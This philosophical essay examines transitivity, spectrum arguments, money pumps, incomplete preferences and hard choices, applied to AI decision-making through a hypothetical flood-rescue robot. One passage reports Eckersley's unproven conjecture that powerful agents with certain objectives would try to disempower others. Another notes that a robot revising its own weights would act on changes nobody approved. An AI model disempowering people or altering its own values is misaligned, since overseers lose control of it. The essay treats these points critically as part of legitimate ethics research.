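Temkin has asked thousands of people in lecture audiences both questions and estimates that over 95% gave these answers to each. The last life would have to be extraordinarily long. If torture is 100 times as intense as a bite, and each step cuts the intensity by 5% and doubles the duration, the series takes about 90 steps and ends with more than 10²⁷ years of bites. Temkin replies that similar arguments work with many people living at the same time.

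Temkin used to conclude that "better than" isn't transitive. He now presents the argument as an impossibility result, in which three attractive claims conflict: transitivity, the judgement about neighbouring lives and the judgement about the first and last lives.

Total utilitarians hold that enough mosquito bites would be worse than torture and that our intuitions about such large numbers are unreliable. Temkin finds this hard to believe, because their view also implies that enough people each getting one lick of a lollipop could outweigh an innocent person's years of agony.

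Others reject one of the judgements about neighbouring lives. They must then accept that, at some step, no increase in duration makes up for a slight reduction in intensity. Pummer (2017), in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*, calls this "hypersensitivity" to intensity and finds it implausible. Strict priority between values has the same weakness.

Pummer also argues that giving up transitivity doesn't avoid the problem. If pain J is worse than the original two years of torture, and a slightly milder pain K can be worse than J by lasting long enough, then it seems that K can also be worse than the original torture by lasting long enough. Torture that lasts longer than two years is worse than the original, so this principle can be applied from there to milder and milder pains. It leads, without assuming transitivity, to the conclusion that some duration of a trivial pain is worse than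 two years of torture.

The principle would follow from transitivity and the judgement about neighbouring pains, but Pummer thinks it is plausible on its own. Temkin could reject the principle by saying that different considerations matter in different comparisons. On his "essentially comparative" view, it makes sense to multiply intensity by duration when two pains are similar, but not when comparing torture with mosquito bites. Unless Temkin can explain why the considerations change, Pummer's argument leaves little reason to blame transitivity.

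### Gaps and vague boundaries

A spectrum argument also fails if some neighbouring options are incommensurable. The best-known case is Derek Parfit's series of populations, in which each population is much larger than the last but its members are slightly worse off. If each population is better than the one before, transitivity leads to the Repugnant Conclusion that, for any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. This conclusion does not follow if two neighbouring populations are on a par, because the step between them is then not an improvement.

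The gap has to persist no matter how large the second population becomes. Otherwise, some larger population would be better and the chain would continue. But Chang's argument for parity assumed that enough changes can turn parity into a clear ranking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chang accepts that persistent parity is generally implausible, because a high enough salary can make one of two careers better, but thinks it may be plausible in these spectra.

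One gap is enough to block the Repugnant Conclusion, but we need at least two to also keep the firm judgement that the mosquito-bite life is better than the torture life. Suppose the only gap is that lives 5 and 6 are unranked. Life 6 is better than the last life, which is better than the first, which is better than life 5. By transitivity, life 6 is better than life 5, which contradicts the assumption that they are unranked.

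Vagueness is another possible explanation. Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, constructs a spectrum argument whose absurd conclusion is clearly due to vagueness. In this argument, one pleasure "outdoes" another if its intensity adds up to more overall and its ecstatic part is no shorter. A slightly milder pleasure that lasts twice as long seems to outdo the original. After many such steps, a barely noticeable pleasure would outdo an ecstatic one, which is absurd because the barely noticeable pleasure isn't ecstatic at all. The argument relies on the false assumption that a slight drop in intensity never turns an ecstatic pleasure into one that isn't.

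If "better than" is vague in a similar way, every way of making it precise has a step at which extra duration stops compensating for lower intensity, but the location of that step varies. Each judgement about neighbouring lives may then be true on some precise meanings and false on others, which would explain why none of them seems clearly wrong. The view still implies a cut-off somewhere, but Thomas replies that anyone who explains "tall" or "ecstatic" this way has already accepted such cut-offs. He thinks vagueness complements parity rather than competing with it, and leaves open whether vagueness is the best explanation of every spectrum argument.

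Giving up transitivity would be a serious step, because expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, assumes it. It would also leave open which option in the spectrum to choose. *Betterness, Spectrum Cases and the Challenge to Transitivity in Axiology* argues that this question has several answers, none of which depends on whether "better than" is transitive.

### The money pump

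The most famous argument against cyclic preferences is that an agent who has them can be exploited. Suppose a stamp collector prefers a red stamp to a green one, green to blue, and blue to red, and will pay 10 cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. She enters a shop with the red stamp.

| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Total paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Red | Blue | 10 cents |
| 2 | Blue | Green | 20 cents |
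| 3 | Green | Red | 30 cents |

She has her original stamp again but has lost 30 cents, and the dealer can repeat the trades. The robot could lose time in a similar way, even without a dealer. If each change of plan takes a minute, it could switch from B to A, then to C, then back to B, and end up with its original plan three minutes late.

The money-pump argument also covers cycles with only one strict preference. Schulte's *Rational Preferences* includes an exercise about exploiting Fred, whose preferences are x ≿ y ≿ z ≻ x. Fred pays a dollar to replace x with z, then swaps z for y and y for x at no charge, so he ends up with x again and one dollar less. This works only if he is willing to trade when he is indifferent.

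The pump assumes that the collector can combine stamps with money, and that she will always be willing to pay something more for a stamp she prefers, however much she has already paid. But she might become less willing to pay as her losses grow.

She could also look ahead. Suppose she knows the three offers in advance and the dealer leaves as soon as she refuses one. If she accepts the second trade, she will accept the third too and end up with the red stamp, 30 cents poorer. If she refuses it, she keeps the blue stamp, which she prefers to the red one, and has paid only 10 cents. She therefore makes one trade and stops. This defence may fail against a dealer who keeps coming back.

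Even a successful pump shows only that acting on cyclic preferences is costly. It doesn't follow that moral betterness is transitive, since a true belief can also be expensive to act on. Pummer, who defends transitivity, thinks that exploitation arguments for it fail. For an AI system, though, the practical cost is a good reason not to follow a cycle one pair at a time. (A similar series of trades threatens agents with incomplete preferences, as the section on choice over time explains.)

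Other arguments for transitivity don't involve money. Donald Davidson compared preference with length, and argued that a relation must be transitive to count as "longer than" or "preferred to". Temkin replies that if "better" means "what we have most reason to rank higher", the meaning of the word can't settle whether those reasons form a transitive order. Another argument is that preferences should guide choice, and a cycle such as A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A doesn't. But indifference doesn't guide choice either, and nobody thinks it's irrational.

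### When the menu changes the ranking

Sometimes a ranking only looks cyclic because the available options have changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dinner guest, Erna, who can take the last apple or nothing. She takes nothing, to be polite, but if there is also an orange, she takes the apple. In another example, a visitor would rather stay for tea than go home, but leaves when his friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine.

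Both violate property α, which requires that an option chosen from a set must also be chosen from any subset that contains it. Erna chooses the apple from {apple, nothing, orange} but not from {apple, nothing}. The robot's earlier choices among A, B and A+ violated property β because its preferences were incomplete. Erna's preferences can be complete and transitive within each set, but they differ between sets.

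Sen argued in 1993 that such choices can make sense for at least three reasons. An option's position in the menu may matter, as when somebody won't take the last apple. The menu may also carry information, as the offer of cocaine does about the friend. And an option may matter because it gives the chooser the freedom to reject it. Fasting, for instance, differs from starving because the person who fasts could have eaten.

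Moral rules about last resorts work in a similar way. If the robot can only carry the man out by force (A) or leave a radio (C), A may be better because nothing else would save his life. If he is also willing to go upstairs (B), force is unnecessary, and A may now be worse than C. The ranking is A ≻ C for the small menu and could be B ≻ C ≻ A for the large one. Neither ranking contains a cycle, but a designer who pools the comparisons without recording the menus gets both A ≻ C and C ≻ A.

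One reply is to describe the options more fully. "Using force as a last resort" and "using unnecessary force" are different acts, so no ranking has been reversed. This is sensible if the designer includes only differences that matter morally. But if every change of menu creates new options, no option ever appears on two menus, and conditions such as α can never be violated.

Menu dependence also weakens the link Temkin draws between essentially comparative value and cycles, because an outcome's value could depend on its alternatives while the ranking within each menu remained transitive. In *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, Handfield distinguishes a stronger and a weaker reading of Temkin's view and argues that the view gives very limited support to intransitivity.

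### Should an AI have one complete ranking?

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have a single, totally ordered objective. The argument relies on theorems in population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. The simplest, due to Gustaf Arrhenius, has four conditions:

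- Quality: some equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
- Dominance addition: raising everybody's welfare and adding people with positive welfare doesn't make a population worse.
- Inequality aversion: for any group at a high level of welfare and any two lower levels, there is a larger group at the lowest level such that putting everyone from both groups at the middle level would be at least as good.
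- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, and one is perfectly equal and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, it is better.

These conditions create a cycle. The welfare levels below are invented, and 3 still counts as very low.

| Population | Who is in it |
| --- | --- |
| P | The high-welfare population from the quality condition, all at 100 |
| Q | The same number of people at 101, plus a much larger group at 1 |
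| R | As many people as Q, all at 2 |
| S | As many people as R, all at 3 |

If the ranking is complete, dominance addition makes Q at least as good as P. If the added group is large enough, inequality aversion makes R at least as good as Q. Egalitarian dominance makes S better than R, so by transitivity S is better than P. But the quality condition makes P at least as good as S. Every complete and transitive ranking therefore violates at least one of these four conditions. Ranking populations by total welfare violates the quality condition, and ranking them by average welfare violates dominance addition.

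Eckersley considers replies that would keep a complete ranking. Learning the objective from people doesn't help, because their answers to pairwise questions will reflect the same conflict, and a learned function that gives each outcome one score must still violate a condition. One could instead accept a violation, as some philosophers do in accepting the Repugnant Conclusion, but Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into a system while people are so uncertain and divided about it.

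He recommends either a partial order or a probability distribution over complete orders, and proves a limit for each. A partial order must leave at least two of the conditions in a cycle unsettled, because if only one were unsettled, the others would settle it by transitivity. The mosquito-bite argument needs two gaps for the same reason. A distribution must give at least one condition in a cycle of n a probability of 1/n or more of being violated. Every complete order violates at least one condition, so the n probabilities add up to at least 1 and cannot all be below 1/n. With the four conditions above, at least one must have a 25% chance or more of being violated.

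The theorems establish that no complete ranking satisfies every condition. A complete ranking could still be acceptable, because one of the conditions may be false, and violating a false condition wouldn't make the ranking worse. Eckersley's conclusion therefore also depends on the claim that designers shouldn't choose which condition to reject while people disagree about it.

A partial order doesn't avoid that choice entirely, because somebody has to decide which two conditions to leave unsettled. If egalitarian dominance is one of them, the system won't always rank a population as better when everybody in it is better off. Leaving the condition unsettled is a weaker commitment than denying it, but it is still a moral position.

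Uncertainty may also disappear when the system acts. If it weights each ranking's scores by that ranking's probability and adds them up, it again has one complete ranking of actions. Eckersley's proposals avoid this by having the system ask for supervision when no action is clearly ahead, or choose at random among actions that are likely enough to be best. He accepts that such rules will sometimes violate the conditions. Much of the safety benefit would then come from the decision rule, and a designer could also require a system with a complete ranking to consult people.

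Eckersley conjectures that powerful agents with open-ended objectives and no uncertainty about them will almost always try to disempower others, while agents with uncertain objectives will try to disempower only those who threaten a wide range of objectives. He doesn't prove either conjecture, and the population theorems don't support them, because the theorems concern which rankings are consistent, not how agents behave.

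Eckersley also expects similar impossibilities for almost any competing objectives, such as freedom and fairness. But competing objectives alone don't create an impossibility, since the weighted sum of protection and consent ranks every option without a cycle. A contradiction arises only if we add principles that the sum can't satisfy, such as the judgement that neither A nor A+ is better or worse than B. The population theorems also don't apply to every decision about lives. A hospital program that schedules operations for a fixed list of patients may never compare populations of different sizes. One that divides a budget between fertility treatment and intensive care affects how many people will exist, so Eckersley's argument applies to it much more directly.

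## What should a decision procedure do when no option is best?

Suppose the rescue robot has rejected the radio on the doorstep (C) because helping the man upstairs (B) dominates it. It can still carry him out over his objection (A) or help him upstairs (B). Both options are maximal and neither is optimal, so Sen's rule permits either, but the robot can only do one. It could pick one arbitrarily, draw lots, apply a secondary criterion, ask a person or deliberate further.

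### Picking and drawing lots

In *Picking vs. Choosing*, Sunstein quotes the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, who say that we "choose" an option when our preferences determine which one we take. Without such a preference we only "pick", as a shopper does with two identical cans of soup. In *The Concept of Picking*, Stone distinguishes picking from a formal lottery such as a coin toss, and argues that picking is as desirable as choosing in the right circumstances.

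A program can pick by a fixed rule or at random. Swanepoel and Corks (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, describe both methods in ensembles, where several neural networks vote on an answer, such as which animal is in a photograph. If "dog" and "cat" tie, the program may follow the tied network with the lowest index number, which gives the same result every time, or it may draw a random number.

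A fixed rule makes the robot predictable, but it can also give one value a permanent advantage. If the program takes the first maximal option on its list, and A comes first, the robot will use force in every house like this one simply because of the list's order. A random draw avoids this bias, is quick and takes little computation. But it treats people in the same position differently, and repeated draws can leave the robot worse off. Suppose it plans to carry the man out with a helmet (A+), switches to B after one coin toss, and then switches to A after another, losing the helmet and gaining nothing in return. *Randomization vs. Selection* shows that such a policy can cost an agent money, as the next section explains.

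Coin tosses also suit some choices better than others. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2026) sees nothing wrong with tossing a coin to choose between a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's buildings. But a coin toss seems wrong for Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother.

Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, is stricter. She thinks it is never "intrinsically permissible" to toss a coin between two options that are on a par, meaning that how the options compare never justifies the toss. In cases of uncertainty, incomparability or vagueness, she thinks the comparison always justifies it. Saving time is a reason separate from how the options compare, so even on Chang's view, a robot in rising water may have a good reason to toss.

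Chang's view is hard to reconcile with her claim that people can "drift" into one of two options on a par, taking it intentionally but without committing to it. Drifting isn't irrational, though she says in an interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), that it "would be a shame". If human rescuers may drift into helping the man upstairs, it is unclear why they may not choose by flipping a coin.

### Using a secondary criterion

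The robot could compare A and B on something its moral evaluation left out, such as how easily it can reverse each decision. Reversibility favours B, because the robot can still carry the man out later if the water reaches the stairs, but it can't undo the use of force. This seems a better guide than a coin toss. But if reversibility matters morally, the designer should arguably have scored it along with protection and consent.

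Some tie-breakers that work for classifying photographs don't make sense for moral choices. According to Swanepoel and Corks, ensembles of neural networks that classify animal photographs often break ties by checking which animal was more common in the training data, how confident the networks were on average, or which known image is most similar. All of these are evidence about which animal is in the picture. The first would not suit a robot deciding whether to use force, because how often earlier robots used force is not evidence that force is better.

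Swanepoel and Corks think that people have another way to break ties. In their example, a hiring manager has two equally good candidates and chooses to treat one candidate's membership of a debating club as her reason for hiring him. They argue that she has created a reason by an act of will, and that AI can't do this. They also argue that random or arbitrary rules are unsuitable when so much is at stake. But the rejected candidate could fairly complain that debating has nothing to do with the job, and he might prefer a coin toss.

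A designer could also settle the matter in advance by programming the robot always to prefer A to B. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023), in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, object that such a robot doesn't recognise the choice as hard, because its settings rank A higher. The rule also doesn't determine whether A is better than B+, which adds a working radio to the life jacket upstairs, so the robot still faces new hard choices. Even so, a robot that faces fewer hard choices may be worth having.

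### Asking a person or deliberating further

Chang proposes that a machine should stop at a hard choice and wait for human input. This works best when there is time and somebody has the authority to decide. Wang describes a study of how far donated livers should travel, in which researchers simulated hundreds of allocation policies. The policies differed in total deaths, fairness between regions and transport distance. The researchers identified the dominated policies and left the choice among the others to policymakers. Once people have chosen a policy, a program can rank the patients for each liver without further human input.

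A self-driving car selects a new trajectory at every time step, so it has no time to ask a person about each hard choice. Wang points out that handing these choices to the driver would defeat the purpose of the car and could cause accidents. Laitinen and Sahlgren make a similar point about a delivery robot that stops and phones its user. For fast decisions, people have to set a rule in advance, with the drawbacks of any preset rule. Engineers already do this when they tune the weights on safety, comfort and progress in test scenarios. But they do it for practical reasons, and Wang says nobody claims the resulting weights are a defensible judgement about how to distribute risk.

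The person the robot asks may not know the answer either. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) argues that people facing a hard trade-off between their own values may be unable to give a morally authoritative answer. An operator who has to press A or B may pick one anyway. It also matters whom the robot asks. The man has already refused to leave, which is why A scores so low on consent. Asking him again wouldn't settle how much his refusal should count against his safety.

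Further deliberation can close what Sen calls a tentative gap. If the robot measures the water and finds that the upper floor will stay dry, B's protection score might rise from 2 to 5, and B would then dominate A. But if the gap is a settled conclusion about the values themselves, more measurement won't close it, and the man's position may get worse while the robot deliberates. The procedure therefore needs a limit on deliberation and one of the other rules to use when it reaches that limit.

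### Can an optimiser tell that a choice is hard?

All of these rules require the robot to identify A and B as unranked. Wang argues that current AI agents can't do this because they are optimisers, and calls this limitation the "Identification Problem". An agent with several objectives usually either maximises a weighted sum of them or looks for options that no other option dominates, and neither method can identify incommensurability.

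For any two options, a weighted sum either ranks one higher or makes them tie. With a weight of 0.6 on protection, the robot scores A at 3.4 and B at 2.8, so it treats A as better. You can't tell from these two scores that a weight of 0.4 would have reversed the result.

Dominance leaves too many kinds of pairs unranked. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. If enjoying cake is one of the values, neither option dominates the other, but nobody would find the choice hard. Dominance also can't distinguish incommensurability from equality. One shopper may value three apples and four oranges the same as one apple and seven oranges, while another may find the two bundles incommensurable. In both cases, neither bundle dominates the other.

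Wang also rejects measuring an agent's hesitation by its "policy entropy", which is high when the agent gives similar probabilities to several actions. A 50/50 split could mean that the agent lacks information, that the options are equally good, or that they are incommensurable.

Wang's argument works against weighted sums and dominance, but not against every way of ranking moral options. For example, the priority rule of Gervois and colleagues can rank saving a life above handing out chocolates while leaving other conflicts unresolved. Wang's remedy also consists of several optimisers working together.

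Wang accepts that language models can describe a choice as hard and explain why, but argues that they aren't weighing real options, because they predict text and so only play the part of a decision-maker. This matters less if a model books the holiday itself, because its user ends up in Lisbon or Barcelona whether or not the model weighed real options. The practical question is whether the model labels the right choices as hard. Wang thinks training it to do so is possible in theory but not in practice, partly because few people can reliably distinguish incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty.

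### Three consequences for alignment

Wang considers the "blockage problem" the most important consequence. Suppose all ethics experts agree, with complete certainty, that several ways of weighing efficiency against fairness are permissible and that none is uniquely correct. An agent that needs one exact set of weights can't represent what they agree on, even though no uncertainty or disagreement remains. Pure utilitarianism and strict rankings of principles avoid the problem, but most value systems proposed for AI are more pluralist.

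Wang's "untrustworthiness problem" is about how people respond to such an agent. If Sartre's student had found his choice easy, we would think something was wrong with him, and we might hesitate to let a machine like that decide for us. The "unreliability problem" is about training data. A record that somebody chose Lisbon doesn't show whether they preferred it or just picked it (a later section discusses this).

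The blockage problem is a serious objection if incommensurability is real. The untrustworthiness problem is a weaker objection, because a chatbot that called every choice hard might seem more trustworthy without making better decisions.

Wang doesn't claim that a machine is defective just because it differs from us. Ordinary computer programs have long made decisions for people without recognising hard choices, and few people have minded. The problem is more pressing for AI agents because they are more general and people supervise them less closely. Wang also accepts that failing to notice hard choices can be useful for an agent, as in driving or automated trading. The argument therefore applies mainly to agents that decide less often and have more time.

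### A panel of weightings

As a remedy, Wang suggests giving an agent several reward models with slightly different weights. The idea comes from Hájek and Rabinowicz, who compare a person's permissible preference orderings to the members of a jury. The ensembles that Swanepoel and Corks describe choose the option with the most votes, but Wang's requires unanimity. If all the models score the same option highest, the agent prefers it. If they all produce a tie, the agent is indifferent. If they disagree, the choice counts as hard.

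Suppose the robot's designers think that any weight on protection from 0.4 to 0.6 is permissible.

| Weight on protection | A | A+ | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.6 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

A is better than C at every weight, although dominance leaves the pair unranked. B is better than A at a weight of 0.4, but A is better at 0.6. Adding the helmet makes A+ better than A at every weight, but whether A+ is better than B still depends on the weight, so the procedure passes the small improvement test. A large improvement would settle the choice. If better equipment raised A's protection score to 7, A would score 3.4 at the lowest weight and be better than B at every weight. Designers need to check only the lowest and highest weights, because the difference between two options' scores changes linearly with the weight.

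The result depends heavily on the range of weights, so designers who can't justify one exact weight still have to justify two end points. If the range runs only from 0.45 to 0.55, A ranks above B under some weights and below it under others, but A+ ranks above B under all of them, so the helmet settles the choice. If the range extends down to 0.3, C beats A at that end by 2.4 to 2.2, so a forced rescue (A) no longer ranks above leaving a radio (C) under every weight.

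The panel also can't classify two options as equal unless their scores are identical, because options with different scores can't tie at both 0.4 and 0.6. If it allowed any range of weights on apples and oranges, it would classify the first shopper's two bundles as incommensurable, which is correct only if several weightings really are permissible. Wang contrasts the proposal with robust optimisation, which assumes that one weighting is correct but unknown. Both methods could use the same numbers, so a split vote can't show whether the choice is hard or the designers are just unsure of the right weighting.

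Wang presents the panel as a concept and doesn't test whether it is technically feasible. The panel would probably be slower and more expensive than a single model.

### Does the final choice hide a weighting?

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that keeping several undominated options only postpones the problem, because the system still has to act. It must then use an implicit weighting, break the tie arbitrarily or ask a person. An implicit weighting brings back the common scale that the designers wanted to avoid. Arbitrary tie-breaking, according to Spizzirri, abandons the claim that the system is aligned with human values. Asking a person about every decision is impractical, and the answers show only what people choose, which may differ from what they ought to choose.

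The objection applies to a preset rule that always favours A over B, since this has the same effect as a weight of more than 1/2 on protection, but it doesn't apply to every selection rule. Suppose a coin toss selects A over B in one house and B over A+ in another. The first choice requires a weight of at least 1/2, and the second at most 3/7. No single weighting could produce both choices, so the coin toss isn't equivalent to a hidden weighting.

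Values still play a part when the final step is arbitrary. In the panel, they ruled out C and made A+ better than A. The coin decides only between options that the designers consider permissible. If they are right, the robot doesn't act against their values whichever way the coin lands. Asking a person also becomes more practical if the robot asks only when the panel splits. Spizzirri's objection is more convincing against the range of weights, because someone's judgement about protection and consent determines which choices reach the coin or the operator.

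### Resolving a hard choice

An agent that can identify hard choices must still resolve them, which Wang calls the "Resolution Problem". To do so, it must form a preference by deliberating, without learning any new facts. Sartre's student could do this by reconsidering what matters most to him, and he would be a somewhat different person afterwards. A coin toss would select an option but leave him without a preference. Wang argues that no known AI can revise its objectives as people do. Some programs modify their own reward functions, but they follow procedures that people designed for human purposes.

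Wang leaves open whether anyone should build an AI that can do more. Such an AI might pursue goals that people don't share, be harder to interpret, and make trade-offs that people should make themselves. One possible benefit is accountability, because a random draw breaks the link between an agent's internal state and what it does. This is a benefit only if we should hold AI agents accountable at all, which Wang notes most philosophers seem to doubt.

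The case for resolution is weak for the rescue robot. If the robot revised its own weights to favour protection, it would use force on the man because of a change nobody had approved. The people who chose a coin toss as the rule could at least answer for it.

### Chang and Goodman on AI design

Chang and the philosopher Bryce Goodman think hard choices reveal a deeper flaw in AI. Machine learning trains a program to raise or lower a single number, the value of its objective function. In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) argues that if some options are on a par, no such number can represent what people value, so AI can't resolve choices between those options. He concludes the same about methods that try to infer a person's reward function from behaviour.

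This confuses the number that guides training with a score for each option. The training number can measure how often a program classifies pairs of options correctly, with "on a par" as one of the classes, so the options themselves wouldn't need scores. Laitinen and Sahlgren consider this kind of training and expect it to be difficult. Because parity isn't transitive, they think the training data would have to record it for each pair, which would make the data very complex. That complexity is a practical obstacle, but it doesn't rule out such training in principle.

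Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, suggests flagging possible cases of parity when the values differ in kind, neither value dominates the other and the data fit several explanations. These signs may reflect only poor data, so a person would still need to check the flagged cases.

Goodman's main example is fairness in hiring. Suppose 50 of 100 male applicants and 25 of 100 female applicants are qualified, and a program recommends exactly those 75 people. The program treats the sexes equally in one sense, since it makes no mistakes about either. But a man is twice as likely as a woman to be recommended, so it violates the definition of fairness that requires equal chances. Goodman cites a proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that several definitions of fairness generally conflict, and concludes that the definitions are on a par. That conclusion doesn't follow from the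 proof, because one definition could still be better for a particular job even if a designer can't satisfy them all.

According to Goodman, people must commit to a definition before a machine can apply it. This follows Chang's view that committing to one of two options on a par creates a new reason to choose it. In *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Cheng reports Chang's argument that a machine could predict what somebody would commit to but could not make the commitment for them. In the Cherwell interview, Chang compares AI to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career. The career may be good, but the child hasn't become the author of her own life. Chang thinks that a machine distorts values when it forces a ranking on options that are on a par, and that doing so at scale leads to misalignment.

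*The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) gives some support to the worry about scale. In ten conflicts between two values, between 52% and 74% of people favoured the more popular side. Where leading AI models also favoured that side, they did so in 87% to 99% of their answers. If many people followed the models' advice, their choices would probably become more uniform. But a divided public doesn't show that the options are on a par, since people may disagree about which is better.

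Wang objects that Chang doesn't specify which kind of AI she means or explain why machines must recognise hard choices when older programs didn't have to. Wang also thinks it unhelpful to judge machines by a definition based on practical reasons, because no current AI responds to such reasons. This last objection doesn't affect Chang's practical proposal, because a program can flag a choice for a person without having reasons of its own. Wang's panel is one way to do this.

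Commitment is most convincing as an account of personal choices. Someone torn between medicine and philosophy can decide what kind of person to be, and Villiger suggests talking to a chatbot may help her find reasons she then adopts as her own. The robot's case is different because the man in the house bears the consequences. A designer's or operator's commitment to protection doesn't obviously give the man a reason to accept being carried out of the house. People may still need to make the decision because they have the authority to make it and can answer for it, not because their commitment makes force the better option.

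## Can incomplete preferences guide choice under risk and over time?

So far the rescue robot has known what each option would achieve and has had to choose only once. In a real flood, a rescue may go wrong, and the robot may get a chance to switch plans after choosing one. Both situations cause problems for incomplete preferences, and some philosophers think these problems are a reason to reject such preferences.

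### Expected utility without completeness

A lottery gives each of several outcomes a probability. In the standard theory of choice under risk, an agent's preferences over lotteries are complete and meet a few other conditions. Such an agent acts as if it gave each outcome a number, called its utility, and chose the lottery with the highest expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

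Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, dropped completeness, which he thought was perhaps the most questionable of the theory's assumptions. He looked for a single utility function that still respects the agent's preferences, so that a strictly preferred lottery always has a higher expected utility and equally good lotteries have the same one. Maximising such a function always selects a maximal lottery. (One of the paper's theorems was false as stated, and Aumann (1964) repaired it by adding conditions.)

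A single function still makes comparisons that the agent doesn't. With a weight of 0.5 on protection, the robot's weighted sum respects dominance, but it also makes carrying the man out (A) and helping him upstairs (B) equally good. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, explains that later work therefore looked for a set of utility functions that together capture the preferences exactly. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved the central result in 2004. If preferences over lotteries are reflexive, transitive, continuous and independent, there is a set U of utility functions such that

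p ≿ q exactly when p's expected utility is at least as high as q's for every function in U.

Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, doesn't change how they compare. Continuity means roughly that if a ranking holds at every step of a converging sequence of lotteries, it also holds at the limit.

For the robot, U could contain one weighted sum for every weight on protection from 0 to 1. Only the weights 0 and 1 need checking, because expected scores change linearly with the weight. So p ≿ q when p's expected scores on protection and consent are both at least as high as q's, which is dominance applied to expected scores. One option can be strictly better than another even if they tie on some of the functions in U. For example, carrying the man out with a helmet (A+) is strictly better than A, although they tie when the weight is 0 and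 only consent counts. The scores now have to measure how much better one outcome is than another, not only which is better, because averaging treats an even chance of 6 or 2 on protection as equal to a certain 4.

Lotteries can also eliminate options that no single option dominates, such as the compromise D, in which the robot wears the man down with warnings. D scores (3, 2), but a coin toss between A and B has higher expected scores on both values, (3.5, 2.5). Evren discusses a stricter standard of choice that rules out options like D for this reason. This is a little strange, because the robot will end up doing A or B, and neither is better than D.

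### Two sealed boxes

*Take the sugar* (Hare, 2010) raises a similar puzzle, now known as opaque sweetening. Suppose a depot has packed two sealed boxes, each with the equipment for one rescue, and the robot can take only one. The packer tossed a coin to decide which equipment went in which box. Let B+ be helping the man upstairs and leaving a radio with the life jacket, which raises the protection score from 2 to 2.5.

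| Coin | Left box | Right box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads | A+ (6, 1) | B (2, 4) |
| Tails | B+ (2.5, 4) | A (5, 1) |
| Expected scores | (4.25, 2.5) | (3.5, 2.5) |

Dominance doesn't rank A+ against B, or B+ against A, so the left box doesn't contain the better rescue however the coin landed. But if protection has weight w, the left box's expected score is higher by 0.75w, so every weighting that gives protection any weight favours the left box.

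Hare thinks we should take the left box. The right box gives an even chance of A or B, and the left box gives an even chance of A+ or B+, improved versions of the same two rescues. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) defend the principle behind this verdict in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. One lottery stochastically dominates another if, for every outcome, it is at least as likely to give something at least as good, and for some outcome it is more likely to do so.

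Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield defend a principle that permits the robot to take either box. It says that an agent need not prefer one lottery to another if there is no state of the world in which it would prefer the first lottery's result to the second's. One argument for this principle appeals to deference. The robot knows that it would not prefer the left box if it could see into both, so it need not prefer the left box now. Another argument is that lotteries matter only because of the outcomes they lead to, and taking the left box can't lead to an outcome that the robot prefers to the one in the right box.

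Francis and Gustafsson answer the deference argument with a simpler pair of boxes. On heads, the left box contains A+ and the right box contains A, and on tails the contents are swapped. The robot knows it would not be indifferent between the boxes if it could see inside, but it should obviously be indifferent now. We therefore can't always adopt the attitudes we know we would have with full information, so the deference argument needs a reason why we can adopt a lack of preference.

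They answer the argument about outcomes by looking at what makes the outcomes good. In Hare's case, consent favours the right box by 3 points on heads and the left box by 3 points on tails, so it favours neither overall. Protection favours the left box by 4 points on heads and the right box by 2.5 on tails. These reasons are all about the outcomes, and together they favour the left box. This answer seems right for the robot, whose scores we can average, but somebody might doubt that real moral values have scales that allow averaging.

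Francis and Gustafsson have another argument that doesn't rely on scales. Suppose the right box instead contained A on heads and B on tails. The left box would then be better whichever way the coin landed, since A+ is better than A and B+ is better than B. So the left box is also better than the original right box, if it makes no difference which side of the coin goes with A and which with B.

The argument that it makes no difference uses a botched rescue, F, that is worse than both A and B on every value. A and F are fully comparable, so the robot shouldn't care whether heads gives A and tails gives F or the reverse. The same is true of B and F. The next step uses four lotteries over three equally likely states.

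| Lottery | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | B | F |
| 2 | F | B | A |
| 3 | B | F | A |
| 4 | B | A | F |

Swapping F with either A or B turns each lottery into the next. Under the "sure-thing principle", states in which two lotteries give the same outcome don't affect how the lotteries compare, so the robot should be indifferent between each lottery and the next. By transitivity, it should also be indifferent between lotteries 1 and 4, which differ only in that A and B are swapped. The view that the robot may still take the right box therefore has a serious drawback, because it requires giving up transitivity, the sure-thing principle, or ordinary reasoning about probabilities, even when the outcomes are comparable.

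Designers have a practical reason to agree with Hare, because one program may run in many houses. Suppose a hundred robots face this choice, each with its own coin toss, and the designers accept any weight on protection from 0.4 to 0.6. If we can add up scores across houses, always taking the left box gives a higher total at every such weight as long as 21 to 79 of the tosses land heads, which is almost certain with fair coins.

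### An argument against incommensurability itself

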